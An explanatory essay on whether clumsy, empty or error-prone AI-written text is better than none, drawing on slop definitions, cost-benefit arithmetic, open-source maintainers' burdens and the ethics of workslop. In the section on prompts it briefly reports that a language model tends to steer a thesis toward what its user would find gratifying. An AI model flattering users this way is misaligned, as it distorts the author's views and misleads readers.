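# Imperfect AI-written prose when the alternative is no writing: benefits, costs and effects on information quality

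## What the claim says and what "imperfect" means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to an instruction. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used such programs to write emails, reports, minutes, summaries and blog posts, including some that nobody would otherwise have written. The results are often clumsy or padded, and some are wrong. Some people think poor writing is better than none, while others think it harms readers more than it helps them, displaces better writing and lowers the quality of what everyone reads.

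Andrew Wheeler's *AI writing is better than no writing* (June 2026) states the first view. Wheeler writes for academics and data analysts, whose work is hard to find because most academic papers are behind paywalls and AI research tools do not pick them up. The article therefore argues that an AI-written blog post about a finding is worth more than no post. This holds on the condition that the author has something worth saying, discloses the use of AI, and checks the result, including the references, which models sometimes invent. Wheeler also advises writing a detailed outline first and showing the model samples of one's own writing.

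Wheeler finds blog and social media posts written with AI "strictly worse" and wrote this post without it. Wheeler defends AI-written text by comparing it with the no-text alternative, meaning whatever would have existed if nobody had produced that text. Wheeler takes that alternative to be nothing, and reports that several posts on the blog, and a book that is about half AI-generated, would never have been finished without AI. A text can be worse than a person's best effort and still better than no text, so the concession about style doesn't weaken the argument as long as nothing would have been written otherwise.

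A technical blog post is a fairly easy case for the claim, because its author knows the subject and can catch mistakes. The claim is harder to defend for other uses. If an hour-long recorded lecture has no written version, a model can turn the audio into a page of text. This helps people who cannot hear the recording or do not have an hour to spare, but they can check the page only by going through the lecture. A model can also draft a complaint to a landlord for a tenant who would not have written one because they lacked practice, confidence or fluency in the language. The tenant knows the facts and can correct the draft, but the landlord receives a letter they did not ask for.

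The third case is the record that nobody has time to keep, such as the minutes of a meeting or the documentation of a piece of software. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes an example in his collection of posts tagged "slop". He had built 78 small web tools, and in March 2025 he added a description of each, generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The people who were at the meeting or wrote the code could easily check such text, but those who rely on it a year later mostly cannot.

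### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the developer adjusts the internal numbers that determine these probabilities until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well, then adjusts them further to make the model more likely to produce answers that people or automatic tests score highly.

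Language models write fluently because the likely next word is nearly always grammatical and conventional. For the same reason, their prose can be somewhat flat. The company blog Better Than Good explains that a model's writing tends by default towards the middle of its training data, with common words, safe constructions and sentences of similar length. People write less evenly. Developers train particular habits away, but new ones tend to appear with the next model.

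A language model learns to write probable sentences, which are usually true on well-covered subjects because the training text is mostly right about them. Where the training text is thin, or the question rests on a mistake, the probable sentence may be false but read just as smoothly. In April 2025 Willison typed an invented phrase, "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", followed by the word "meaning", into Google's search box. Google's AI summary explained it as a saying about small efforts failing against large events, and added two unrelated links. A model that works from a transcript or search results makes fewer such errors because it has better material, though it can still add things that the source does not contain.

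### Clumsy, empty and false text

"Imperfect" covers at least three faults, and people arguing about AI writing often switch between them. Suppose a team met and decided to move a software release from Friday to Monday because a payment test had failed. AI-written minutes of the meeting could go wrong in different ways.

Clumsy text has sound content in an awkward, repetitive or overlong style:

> Following a robust discussion, the team aligned on a pivotal shift: the release moves from Friday to Monday. The reason? A failed payment test.

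Imperfect AI-written prose, as meant here, contains everything a colleague needs but is clumsily written. Wang (2026), in *Why Is AI Bad at Writing?*, compares it to a dish with the right flavour and the wrong texture, and complains especially of short, dramatic sentences that stress every point until none stands out. To measure the differences, *The Economist* asked four leading chatbots to write versions of its articles from AI-generated summaries, then compared 55,940 sentences of human and machine prose. In the passages that Gruber (2026) quotes, the magazine found that the machine versions had longer sentences, fewer commas and more words with Latinate endings. The chatbots also did not quote experts, though the test may partly explain this, because a model working from a summary without web access has no interviews to quote. Clumsy writing can still make a text useless if it puts readers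 off. In a survey of 668 developers cited by Cantrill (2026) in *The revolt of the reader*, 78% said that they stop reading as soon as they detect a language model.

Empty text reads well and lacks the substance that its task requires:

> The team held a productive discussion of the release timeline. Members weighed several factors and agreed on clear next steps.

Every sentence there is true, but a colleague who missed the meeting still does not know when the release is. *A small experiment in academic writing* (Poy, 2026) gives a longer example. Poy asked one of Google's cheapest models, in a single sentence, for 1,500 words on how historians have written about Argentine labour before 1930, and got an answer in a second or two. Poy, who knows the subject very well, found no glaring errors but judged the text imprecise, bland and very superficial, and in places a bit misleading. Readers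 in a hurry can miss such faults. Willison quotes a science teacher who described AI-generated lesson slides that repeated the same few sentences and left out material on the test. Almost every colleague in the room agreed to use them after a quick look.

False text states things that are untrue or are not in its source:

> The team moved the release to Tuesday because the design was unfinished.

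This is the best written of the three examples, so its style gives the reader no reason to doubt it, and they may plan around Tuesday. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that attached invented books to real authors, in a bought-in section that nobody at the newspaper's owner had reviewed. A model can also introduce this fault into a text that a person drafted. Counter Craft's *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* (2026), an essay by a novelist who also teaches, describes student drafts in which a model corrected the grammar but often completely changed the meaning. This is the most worrying fault for the tenant with the complaint, because a person who struggles to write the letter may also struggle to notice that the improved version makes a different complaint.

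The faults also occur together. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison in May 2026, described bug reports in which somebody had observed a real problem and then had a model reword it. The resulting reports were long, confidently worded and mostly wrong about the cause, and the useful observation was hard to find. One can't judge whether such a report is "good enough" without specifying which fault is meant. A maintainer can put up with the padding, but the wrong diagnosis can send them to the wrong part of the code.

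### What counts as slop

Critics call much of this output "slop", but they do not agree on what the word means. Willison (2024), who helped to spread the term, compared it with "spam" in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. Just as not all promotional email is spam, not all AI-generated content is slop. Willison applied the word to text that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", and later shortened the definition to content that is both unrequested and unreviewed. By this definition, a lecture summary that a viewer asks for is not slop even if nobody checks it, and neither is the tenant's letter, provided the tenant reads it through before sending it.

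A second test for slop, from a social media post that Willison quoted in March 2026, is whether the text "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". This is a fair complaint about a colleague who forwards raw chatbot output and leaves others to work through it, but it is too broad as a general test. A lecture summary that takes a few seconds to produce and two minutes to read counts as slop even when it saves the viewer an hour. Whether a text is better than nothing depends on what the reader gets for the effort of reading it, which the test leaves out.

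The most developed definition of AI slop comes from *AI Slop*, a September 2026 draft by Boston University law professors Silbey and Hartzog, which proposes three elements. Negligible exertion means that little thought, revision or judgment went into the text. Asymmetrical imposition means that the recipient has to make up for the shortfall by rereading, filling gaps and correcting errors. Domain degradation means that such output, at scale and over time, wears down the practices of the field it enters. Each element is a matter of degree, so a text can be more or less sloppy. The definition leaves out quality because, as ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026) explains, a test of quality would condemn every clumsy first draft and miss the polished report that nobody will vouch for.

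Silbey and Hartzog also make an exception to their definition of slop that bears closely on Wheeler's claim, since it is nearly the "better than nothing" argument. AI-generated earthquake alerts and low-stakes live translation take almost no effort to produce, and their recipients have to cope with the mistakes. Silbey and Hartzog still don't count them as slop, because they don't harm the field and may improve it. The alerts, for example, supply information that people could not have produced themselves.

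| Definition | What makes a text slop | Could slop still be better than nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | Nobody requested it and nobody reviewed it | Yes; the definition leaves the effect on the reader open |
| Effort test | Reading it takes more effort than making it | Yes; the reader's benefit plays no part |
| Merriam-Webster dictionary | Low quality, made with AI, usually in quantity | Yes; low quality can still be worth something |
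| Silbey and Hartzog | Little exertion, a burden on recipients, damage to a field | Hardly; damage is part of the meaning |

Anyone who adopts the last definition has to find out whether a text does damage before calling it slop. That is reasonable for a policy, but it means that calling a text slop cannot be evidence in the dispute. An automatic summary of one obscure lecture is much like the earthquake alert. A hundred thousand such summaries, filling the search results for every lecture, might degrade the field they were meant to serve, even though the wording of each page could be the same in both cases.

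Even the looser definitions imply some disapproval. *AI Slop*, a literature review by MINT, a research group that works on the ethics of AI, notes that nearly everybody who uses the word is condemning something, and that "low quality" is already a judgment. It recommends separating the kind of text, the harm it is supposed to do, and the remedy. People also judge quality differently. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had expert writers mark up 150 news articles and 100 answers to questions. The experts' yes-or-no verdicts on whether a text was slop varied, although features such as coherence and relevance helped to explain them.

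Some scholars use the term "slop" and still defend what it describes. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, argue that slop meets a real demand, because people collectively want more content than humans can supply. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that this reasoning neglects the social and technical setting in which slop circulates. Their dispute is partly about whose benefit counts. A text may satisfy the person who wanted it but burden others, as happens in offices with "workslop", AI-generated work that a colleague has to repair.

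### How good the prose is in late 2026

The best models now write competently, but writing remains one of their weaker skills. *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (Zhang, 2026), a hands-on test for the Chinese technology site ifanr in November 2026, found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design but still lacking as a writer. Anthropic's testers report that its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, communicates more clearly than earlier versions, according to a statement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On a wider range of office tasks, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

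The quality of an AI draft depends heavily on the instructions. When a writer at Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, gave a model detailed directions and source material for an article, the draft was "decent", with a clichéd ending that needed work. Poy's bland essay came from a one-sentence prompt to a cheap model. This is a problem for the claim that AI writing beats no writing, because the claim is about people who are short of time or skill. A person too busy to write the minutes is probably also too busy to prepare an outline and check the draft, and so may get something closer to Poy's essay than to Techdirt's article.

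Defenders of AI prose often answer that most human prose is bad too. Wheeler calls the way academics write "mostly horrid". According to AI Productivity's *The Economist's Blunt Take*, *The Economist* concluded that bots are often bad writers but so are most humans. Counter Craft partly agrees. In 2026 a story full of meaningless metaphors, probably written or rewritten by a model, was a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The essay blames the judges' standards more than the software. MINT replies to the defenders that the hack writers of earlier centuries at least had to pay for paper and typesetting, whereas another page of AI text costs almost nothing.

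The observation about human prose is sound, but instead of Wheeler's conclusion, it suggests that a machine could take over a good deal of existing writing without much loss. Plenty of dull human memos were not worth reading, so the observation does not show that an additional text would be.

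## The argument step by step, with costs and benefits counted

Wheeler defends AI writing only on certain conditions, and blames "slop merchants" for filling the web with posts that waste space. Similar conditions apply to minutes, letters and lecture summaries, and together they make an argument with four premises:

1. Without the machine there would be no text.
2. The text gives its readers more than it costs them to read.
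3. Its undetected errors do less harm than ignorance would.
4. Its effects on everyone else are small.

If all four are true, producing the text is better than not producing it. Each is a matter of degree, so a strong case on one can make up for a slight weakness in another, but a serious failure on any one is enough to make the conclusion false. The minutes of the meeting that moved a software release to Monday could fail on any of them. If a colleague would otherwise have sent a two-line message with the new date, the minutes have to be better than that message, not just better than nothing. If they run to nine pages for one decision, they take more of the readers' time than the decision is worth. If they give the wrong day, the team would have been better off knowing nothing and asking. If the software emails them to four hundred people who don't need them, the small nuisance to each person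 can add up to more than the team gains.

### What one reader gains or loses

Simple arithmetic with illustrative, unmeasured figures shows how the benefit, the reading time and the errors trade off. Let *b* be the value of a correct text to a reader, *c* the time and attention spent reading it, *e* the chance of an error that the reader does not notice, and *h* the harm of acting on that error. The values of *b*, *c* and *h* are in minutes, and the baseline is having no text at all.

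The reader gets *b* with probability 1 − *e*, suffers *h* with probability *e*, and pays *c* either way. On average, the reader gains when

(1 − *e*)*b* − *c* − *eh* > 0

Solving for *e* gives the break-even error rate, above which the reader would be better off without the text:

(*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *h*)

The numerator is the benefit of a correct text minus the value of the time spent reading it. The denominator is the benefit a misled reader misses plus the harm the error causes.

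Suppose that a correct summary is worth ten minutes to the reader, takes two minutes to read, and loses the reader half an hour if it misleads them. It is then worth reading if it misleads fewer than 20% of readers, which is the net benefit of a correct summary (8 minutes) divided by the difference between a correct and a misleading one (40 minutes). If clumsy prose doubles the reading time to four minutes, the limit falls to 15%. If a two-minute summary gives medical advice and a mistake loses the reader ten hours, the limit is about 1.3%.

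| Text | *b* | *c* | *h* | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 10 | 2 | 30 | 20% |
| The same summary, clumsily written | 10 | 4 | 30 | 15% |
| Summary of medical advice | 10 | 2 | 600 | about 1.3% |
| Empty summary | 0 | 2 | 30 | None; the reader loses even without errors |

Clumsy prose therefore usually matters less than undetected errors. For the ordinary summary, two extra minutes of reading do a reader as much harm as five extra undetected errors per hundred texts. For the medical summary, they do as much harm as a third of an extra error per hundred. The conclusion holds even without the extreme figure for medical harm. Doubling the harm in the ordinary case, from 30 to 60 minutes, lowers the break-even rate to about 11%, a bigger fall than doubling the reading time causes.

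The rule no longer holds when the prose is very bad. If the summary takes ten minutes to read, the break-even rate is zero, so reading it brings no net benefit even if it is fully accurate. Readers can limit that loss by abandoning a tedious text after a paragraph, but they can't do the same with a mistake they haven't noticed. Empty text also fails, because *b* is zero and everyone who opens it loses the time it takes to discover that.

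The number of errors that get through depends on the reader as well as the software. If a fifth of texts contain a serious mistake and readers catch half of them, *e* is 10%. Readers are likely to catch a larger share of the mistakes in the tenant's letter than in a lecture summary.

There is some reason to expect that many errors get through. In *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, Grunewald (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph introducing AI chip smuggling, a subject on which Grunewald had written a report. The result looked reasonable, but Grunewald listed eight faults in its six sentences. For example, it called the chips "compact", although smugglers usually move whole, bulky servers and ship them openly under a false label. It also gave a range of estimates that was literally correct but misleading, because the low figures are almost certainly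 wrong. Grunewald thinks a non-specialist would have missed most of these faults. Claude's meeting summaries have the same problem, even when it has the full transcript and examples of good summaries.

This is one expert's reading of one paragraph. Several of the eight faults are vague phrases, which make the text less useful but don't mislead anyone. A newcomer would still have learned that smuggling happens and roughly how it works. Grunewald's example is good evidence that subtle errors are common and hard to see, but weaker evidence of how much harm they do, because that depends on what the reader does next.

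The harm also depends on what the reader would have done without the text. A patient with no written advice may guess at a dose, and a text that replaces bad guesses with an occasional error can be an improvement. But people who know they lack information can ask for it. Without meeting minutes, a colleague would quickly ask someone for the release date, but would have no reason to ask if the minutes gave the wrong one. False text is therefore more harmful when the reader could easily have found out the truth than when there was nobody to ask.

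Readers can also check a text before they rely on it. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) includes this choice in a mathematical model of research publishing, where a reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or spend time verifying it and use it only if it is correct. If a correct result is worth *V* and an incorrect one does damage *D*, trusting a paper is better than ignoring it when the chance of error is below *V*/(*V* + *D*). This threshold is the break-even rate above with a reading time of zero.

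In Kuhle's model, checking is worthwhile only for texts of moderate reliability. If checking the ordinary summary takes three minutes, and reading time is left out, a reader should ignore a summary that is less than 30% likely to be correct, check one that is between 30% and 90% likely, and trust anything above that. For the medical summary, the upper limit for checking rises to 99.5%. Checking the ordinary summary is never worthwhile if it takes more than seven and a half minutes. Checking a summary of an hour-long lecture takes far longer than that, so nearly all its readers will either trust it or ignore it.

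### The writer, the number of readers and everyone else

A full account needs three more quantities: the writer's gain *w*, the number of readers *n*, and the external cost *x*, which falls on people who neither wrote the text nor chose to read it. The total is

*w* + *n*[(1 − *e*)*b* − *c* − *eh*] − *x*

If the undetected error rate is 10%, each reader gains four minutes from the ordinary summary. Fifty readers gain 200 minutes, and if the writer gains another 30, the summary is worth producing unless everyone else loses more than 230 minutes in total. If the prose is clumsy and the error rate is 20%, each reader loses two minutes. Fifty readers then lose 100 minutes, which outweighs the writer's gain of 30.

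The number of readers also determines how much checking is worth the writer's time. Suppose an hour of checking cuts the rate of undetected errors from 10% to 5%. This saves each reader of the ordinary summary two minutes on average, so the hour is wasted if there are ten readers but worthwhile if there are fifty. For the medical summary, it saves each reader just over half an hour on average, so two readers are enough to justify the checking.

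The writer mostly gains time, or a post or letter that would otherwise not exist. Grunewald argues that writers also lose something, because putting an argument into sentences is how they discover that it doesn't work. But when the alternative is no writing, they would not have made that discovery anyway, so the loss is real only for people who would otherwise have written the piece themselves.

The formula doesn't include the writer's effort, although some critics treat it as decisive. Furze, in *The Effort Economy of Slop*, builds on the effort test for slop. Furze argues that in most communication the writer does more of the work than the reader, and that a sentence revised six times is easier to read. With generated text, the writer does almost none of the work, while the reader has to look for invented facts, judge the quality and work out where the text came from. Furze compares this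 to flat-pack furniture and self-service checkouts, which also pass work on to the customer. The comparison can also support the other side, because someone who can't afford a ready-made wardrobe may be glad to assemble one. Effort is still useful as evidence, because a person who spent ten seconds on a text has probably not checked it, so the error rate is likely to be high.

The external cost is easiest to see in software development. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes what happened at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026 the project stopped paying people for reporting security flaws, because plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its reviewers' time. By October its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that invented flaws had largely disappeared. Accurate reports kept arriving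 in large numbers, often hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive. According to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg was already spending hours a day on such reports in April and described many of them as "really good".

Curl is an exception to the rule that clumsy writing matters less than error. A maintainer can't give up on a tedious security report after one paragraph, because the flaw may be real. Stenberg does not call these reports slop, since they identify real problems. Baltes and colleagues apply the word to the padding, which adds work without helping anyone assess the flaw. Both positions make sense. Finding a real flaw in a program that so many people rely on is worth far more than a maintainer's afternoon, but a ten-line report would have been just as useful and taken much less of the maintainer's time.

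Extra texts can also be worthless because they repeat one another. Baltes and colleagues report that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many contributors were using the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs. The tenth report of a bug adds nothing to the first, even if all ten are equally accurate and well written.

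Baltes and colleagues regard this as a tragedy of the commons. Each herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets the whole benefit but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so the herders together ruin the pasture. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time. As long as a person has to check each contribution, total reviewing time grows with the number of contributions, however easy they are to generate. For an earlier study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts by developers. One developer described a team with six reviewers that received thirty proposed changes a day. The posts are good evidence of how this burden arises but poor evidence of how often it does, because the researchers found the discussions by searching for the phrase "AI slop".

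External effects can also be positive. Baltes and colleagues cite Prause's argument that software documentation has little value for the individual developer but that its absence does great harm to society. If so, developers will tend not to write it unless writing takes almost no effort, and a clumsy machine-written page may help many people who had no part in producing it. In the formula, *x* would then be negative.

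A large number of texts can do damage even if each one is worth reading. In Kuhle's model, authors produce more papers as writing takes less effort, but the attention available for checking stays the same, so readers stop reading papers by little-known authors and stop checking papers by established ones. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks, and readers decide whether to use a paper only by its author's reputation. Kuhle derives this from assumptions about how authors and readers behave and offers no data. The process also reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. Still, the result is a problem for Wheeler's recommendation of AI-written posts to academics whose work nobody finds, because a post may help the first few who try it but do little for anyone once they all do.

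### Whether unmet demand proves a benefit

Kommers and colleagues ask why slop keeps spreading if it is worth so little. They argue that everyone would gladly read or watch some content that nobody makes, because the audience is too small to justify the cost. Economists call the balance between the benefit to consumers and the cost of production "optimum product diversity". AI brings the cost close to zero, so content can be worth making for a tiny audience even if it is not very good.

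A guide to one village's bus connections, for instance, might save each of ten readers four minutes. Few people would spend two hours writing it to save others forty minutes in total, but the guide becomes worthwhile if a model can draft it and a resident can check it in ten minutes. The "better than nothing" argument is most persuasive in cases like this, where no one has written the text because doing so by hand would take more time than it saves.

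Kommers and colleagues write that many children would love to see their father dancing wildly in his underwear, and that AI can supply the video even though he won't do it. Nishal and colleagues quote this example in their reply and object that it is private. Kommers and colleagues define slop partly by mass production and a lack of anything to communicate, while the child is making a joke for an audience of one. The example would show a benefit to society only if that benefit were just the sum of individual satisfactions, a view Nishal and colleagues reject.

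They also dispute that the demand for slop already exists independently of the companies that profit from it. Technology companies design their services to keep people engaged, which creates some of that demand. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how ordinary people understand AI slop, supports this. It describes how TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram pay creators who produce slop while developing their own AI tools. Their recommendation systems treat likes and shares as proof that users want more, even though some may come from bots.

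Nishal and colleagues also argue that a near-zero price for the person typing the prompt leaves out harms to society. They name the growing power of large technology companies, environmental damage, loss of privacy (nobody asked the father's permission), and political manipulation through sheer volume.

The privacy objection weakens Kommers and colleagues' account of slop more than it weakens the claim that imperfect text is better than none. A text that one person requests and nobody else sees takes up almost none of other people's time, so the claim is safest for private use. The demand objection is convincing for social media feeds, but a deaf viewer's wish to know what a lecturer said does not come from a platform. Nishal and colleagues acknowledge that the social harms apply to generative AI in general, but argue that the volume of slop makes them worse. Their reply shows that Kommers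 and colleagues' account is incomplete, but they do not estimate any of these harms, so it remains unclear whether the harms would outweigh the benefits.

The weakest step in the defence is the inference from popularity to value. When a text takes almost no effort or money to make, people will make it for even a very small chance of gain, so its spread is evidence that producers expect to benefit, but little evidence about whether readers do. Kommers and colleagues partly concede this, since their list of uses includes employees who produce banal documents they don't believe in and dictators who need propaganda. The effort and money that writing used to take prevented some useful texts, such as the bus guide, as well as some propaganda.

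### Whether a net benefit is enough

Total benefits can exceed total harms even when one person benefits and another is harmed. In *AI Workslop*, De Fine Licht (2026) argues that whether it is wrong to produce workslop depends on how severe the harm is, whether the sender could have avoided it, whether it would have occurred anyway, and how it compares with the benefit.

In one of de Fine Licht's examples, a worker saves thirty minutes by sending a largely unreviewed AI draft, which a colleague then spends an hour correcting. Together they lose thirty minutes, which is already a reason against sending it. De Fine Licht also objects that the reason against harming someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce a benefit of the same size. So even a worker who saved an hour by taking up thirty minutes of a colleague's time could not justify it just by pointing to the net time saved.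 Saving the hour to avoid effort is a weak justification, while saving it for a more urgent task or to protect someone from harm is a better one.

This asymmetry is controversial. Classical act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total results, gives equal harms and benefits equal weight, as de Fine Licht acknowledges. Someone who holds that view can use the formula as it stands, but anyone who accepts the asymmetry has to give harms to others more weight. De Fine Licht does not propose a number for that weight.

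Redundancy is the moral version of the "no text otherwise" point, since both compare what happened with what would have happened without the machine. If the colleague would otherwise have spent ninety minutes writing the whole report alone, an hour spent repairing a bad draft is no new burden, and the draft has saved half an hour. If nobody needed the report, the entire hour is a new burden. De Fine Licht adds that AI can create burdens of its own, such as invented details, a misleading structure or unwarranted confidence. A person's badly worded bug report would also have taken some of a maintainer's time, but the confident wrong diagnosis that a model added to it is an additional harm. Redundancy excuses only the part of the burden that would have existed anyway. Under some moral views it does not excuse even that part, because contributing to a harm can be wrong even if the harm would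 have happened regardless.

Avoidability depends on a different comparison, between what the sender did and what else the sender could have done. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* discusses a similar problem, devised by Joe Horton, in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because you could save both without sacrificing more. So an act can be wrong even when it is better than doing nothing and doing nothing would have been permissible.

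Much the same can happen with meeting minutes. Suppose a worker who had no duty to write any has four accurate bullet points, and can either send them or have a model expand them into two padded pages. The padded version is more useful than no minutes, but sending the bullet points would take no more effort and would save every reader time. Still, it would be odd to conclude that a worker who refuses to send the bullet points should send nothing. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* argues that saving only one child is wrong, but can be permissible given that you are not going to save both. A critic who asks for the bullet points and a defender who prefers padded minutes to none can therefore both be right.

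De Fine Licht argues that producing workslop is wrong when it imposes substantial, nonredundant burdens that the sender could have prevented without excessive sacrifice. It can be permissible when the harm is minor, when the workload makes it practically unavoidable, or when a team has agreed to treat AI drafts as rough starting points. Even when producing it is wrong, the worker does not always deserve blame. If the worker had an impossible deadline or was ordered to use AI, more of the responsibility lies with the managers who set those conditions.

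In rare cases, people may be obliged to produce imperfect AI-written text. This duty arises only if limited AI-assisted output is the only feasible way to prevent a greater harm, such as severe burnout or a breakdown across several important tasks, and does not expose outsiders to grave risks. De Fine Licht treats serious harm to patients, clients and citizens as a barrier to any such duty because they, unlike colleagues, usually cannot agree to accept rough drafts and share the work of repairing them. An exhausted doctor has no obligation to let a model draft clinical notes if that puts patients at risk. A lawyer likewise does not have to meet a deadline with an unverified AI-generated filing, because one invented citation could endanger the client's case.

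## Whether the alternative really is no writing

People who write with AI often rest their whole defence on the premise that the text would not exist without it. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026) describes a blog of philosophical articles produced with Anthropic's Claude alongside a full-time job. An editor had advised people to write the text themselves once their thinking was clear. Stafiniak replies that for many people the text then never gets written, so their choice is "between AI-written and unwritten".

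The same article gives a reason to check whether the alternative really was no writing. Stafiniak's ideas already existed in notebook fragments and conversation logs, though not in a form that anyone else could use. Wheeler says that several posts and a book would not have been "finished" without AI, which could mean no draft at all or one abandoned halfway. Nobody can observe what a particular person would have written without the model, and a person who wants to justify using one has a reason to say "nothing".

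What is described as "no writing" may actually be one of at least four other outcomes. The author might have published a rougher text they wrote themselves, or shared their notes or prompt unedited. The reader might have generated a text with their own AI, or somebody might have written a better one later. In each case, the AI-written text is worth only what it adds beyond that alternative.

An AI-written summary can be better than no text but worse than what the author would otherwise have sent. In the earlier arithmetic, the ordinary summary with a 10% rate of undetected errors leaves each reader four minutes better off than no text. Suppose the author would otherwise have sent a short note that is worth eight minutes, takes one minute to read and misleads 2% of readers. The note would leave each reader about six minutes better off than no text, so readers would be better served by the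 note than by the summary.

### The author's own rough text

When the author would otherwise have written a rough text, AI adds polish and perhaps completeness. The benefit depends on how bad the rough text would have been. A fluent colleague who needs to announce a new release date gains almost nothing, because two blunt lines are enough. A tenant who struggles with the language gains more, since a landlord may misunderstand a rough letter or not take it seriously.

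Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, gives the example of a researcher with good data who reads English easily but writes it slowly. A publishable page takes her three hours, compared with one for a native speaker, and reviewers still complain about the language. A language model removes most of this extra work without changing her evidence. She would probably have written the paper anyway, so premise 1, that the alternative is no writing, is probably false in her case, but she still benefits.

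"I would have written nothing" is also easier to believe about a programming book than about a short post. Wheeler's own post, written without AI, makes its point in a few hundred informal words. Most people with one finding to report could write something similar, but far fewer could produce a rough version of a programming book in their spare time.

### "I would rather read the prompt"

Readers who dislike AI prose often ask for the instructions that produced it. *just posting some prompts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two such requests. Jacob Falkovich wants to read the writer's own words. He accepts that a model writes well enough when you tell it exactly what you want to say, to whom and how, but asks why the writer should then tell only Claude. Byrne Hobart wants the prompt as raw material, so that ChatGPT can write the essay "in the context of my interests".

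The case for Falkovich's request is that a model has no information about the author's situation beyond what the author gives it. When it expands a worker's four bullet points into two pages, everything it adds is general knowledge, padding or invention. A colleague who receives only the bullet points gets all the worker's facts, without additions that could be mistaken for them.

Stafiniak's article contains a small example of such an addition. Its postscript, drafted by Claude, described a friend who had challenged the authors after reading a draft. Stafiniak left the sentence in but added a note that the friend had never seen the article, which readers could not otherwise have known. Stafiniak admits that some of the blog's arguments, examples and citations come from the model and stay in because they are interesting, even where they don't match Stafiniak's considered views. A model also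 tends to develop a thesis in the direction its user would find gratifying. The original prompt would show readers what the author believed before that happened.

The request makes sense when a model has expanded a short input, but much less sense when it has condensed a long one. The prompt for a lecture summary is a few words of instruction attached to an hour of speech, and the reader wanted the summary to avoid that hour. Stafiniak's articles are a mixed case. Each comes out of several hours of conversation, and the full log would contain every repetition and wrong turn.

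A prompt also leaves out what the author did afterwards. Suppose an author gives a model three ideas, gets twenty back, and keeps the seven good ones. That selection is the author's work, and a reader who sees only the prompt misses it. The reader also misses the author's checking. If the author removed two invented references, a reader who runs the prompt again may get new ones.

Notes can be hard to use because people leave out what they already know. They can also be unsuitable to send. The tenant's prompt might mention an illness, or say that the tenant would accept half the money, which the landlord should not find out. The number of readers also matters. If fifty readers each need three extra minutes to understand the notes, they lose two and a half hours in total, so an author who can turn the notes into an accurate page in ten minutes should do so. For a single colleague who knows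 the project, the notes are usually better. An author who is unsure can attach the notes to the finished text and let readers choose.

### What readers could generate themselves

Hobart's request assumes a reader who has a model and knows what to ask it. Such a reader has little use for text made from public knowledge. Anyone could have generated Poy's bland essay on Argentine labour history within seconds from the same one-sentence prompt. Readers who generate their own version can also fit it to what they already know and ask the model follow-up questions.

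AI-written text is still valuable where it depends on material that the reader's own model can't access. The best example is the paywalled research that Wheeler wants to publicise. Readers could not have generated a post's report of such a finding, though they could have generated its three paragraphs of background on the field. Less AI-written text will have this value if research tools get better access to papers.

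Publishing one text has two other advantages over leaving everyone to generate their own. People can come across a page on a subject they would never have thought to ask about. And when a reader finds a mistake in a published page, the author can correct it for everyone, while private answers may each contain different mistakes that nobody else sees.

### Writing as thinking

Grunewald argues that people who delegate their sentences to AI miss the flaws in their own arguments. This objection applies only to people who would otherwise have written the text themselves. Fourie models what these people lose and what everyone else might gain.

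Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University who used AI tools for much of the paper's drafting and derivation, treats writing as producing both a manuscript now and the judgement the author will have later. AI can improve the manuscript by letting the author examine more versions of an argument. An author with forty hours who needs seven to draft each version and one to check it can examine five. If a model cuts drafting to one hour, the author can examine twenty. Even if drafting took no time, the author could examine only forty, because the author would still have to spend an hour checking each one.

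Judgement works differently, because it grows with practice and fades without it. In slightly simplified form, Fourie's equation is

*J*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*J*(now) + *L*(*g*, *r*, *v*, *f*)

where *J* is judgement and *δ* is the share that fades through disuse. *L* is what the author learns from four activities: first putting the problem into words (*g*), revising (*r*), verifying against sources (*v*) and getting feedback (*f*). Asking a model to polish an account the author has already worked out need not reduce *g*. Asking it for the account in the first place does.

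For a person who would have written nothing, all four activities are zero without the model, and judgement fades. If that person now checks and revises a machine draft, *v* and *r* rise above zero, and they get more practice than before. If they publish the draft unread, they still learn nothing. Someone who would have written the text loses *g* and has to make up for it elsewhere. Many people are in between. A worker who used to write up one project in four, and now has a model write up all of them, gets three extra reports for every four projects but loses the practice of writing the fourth.

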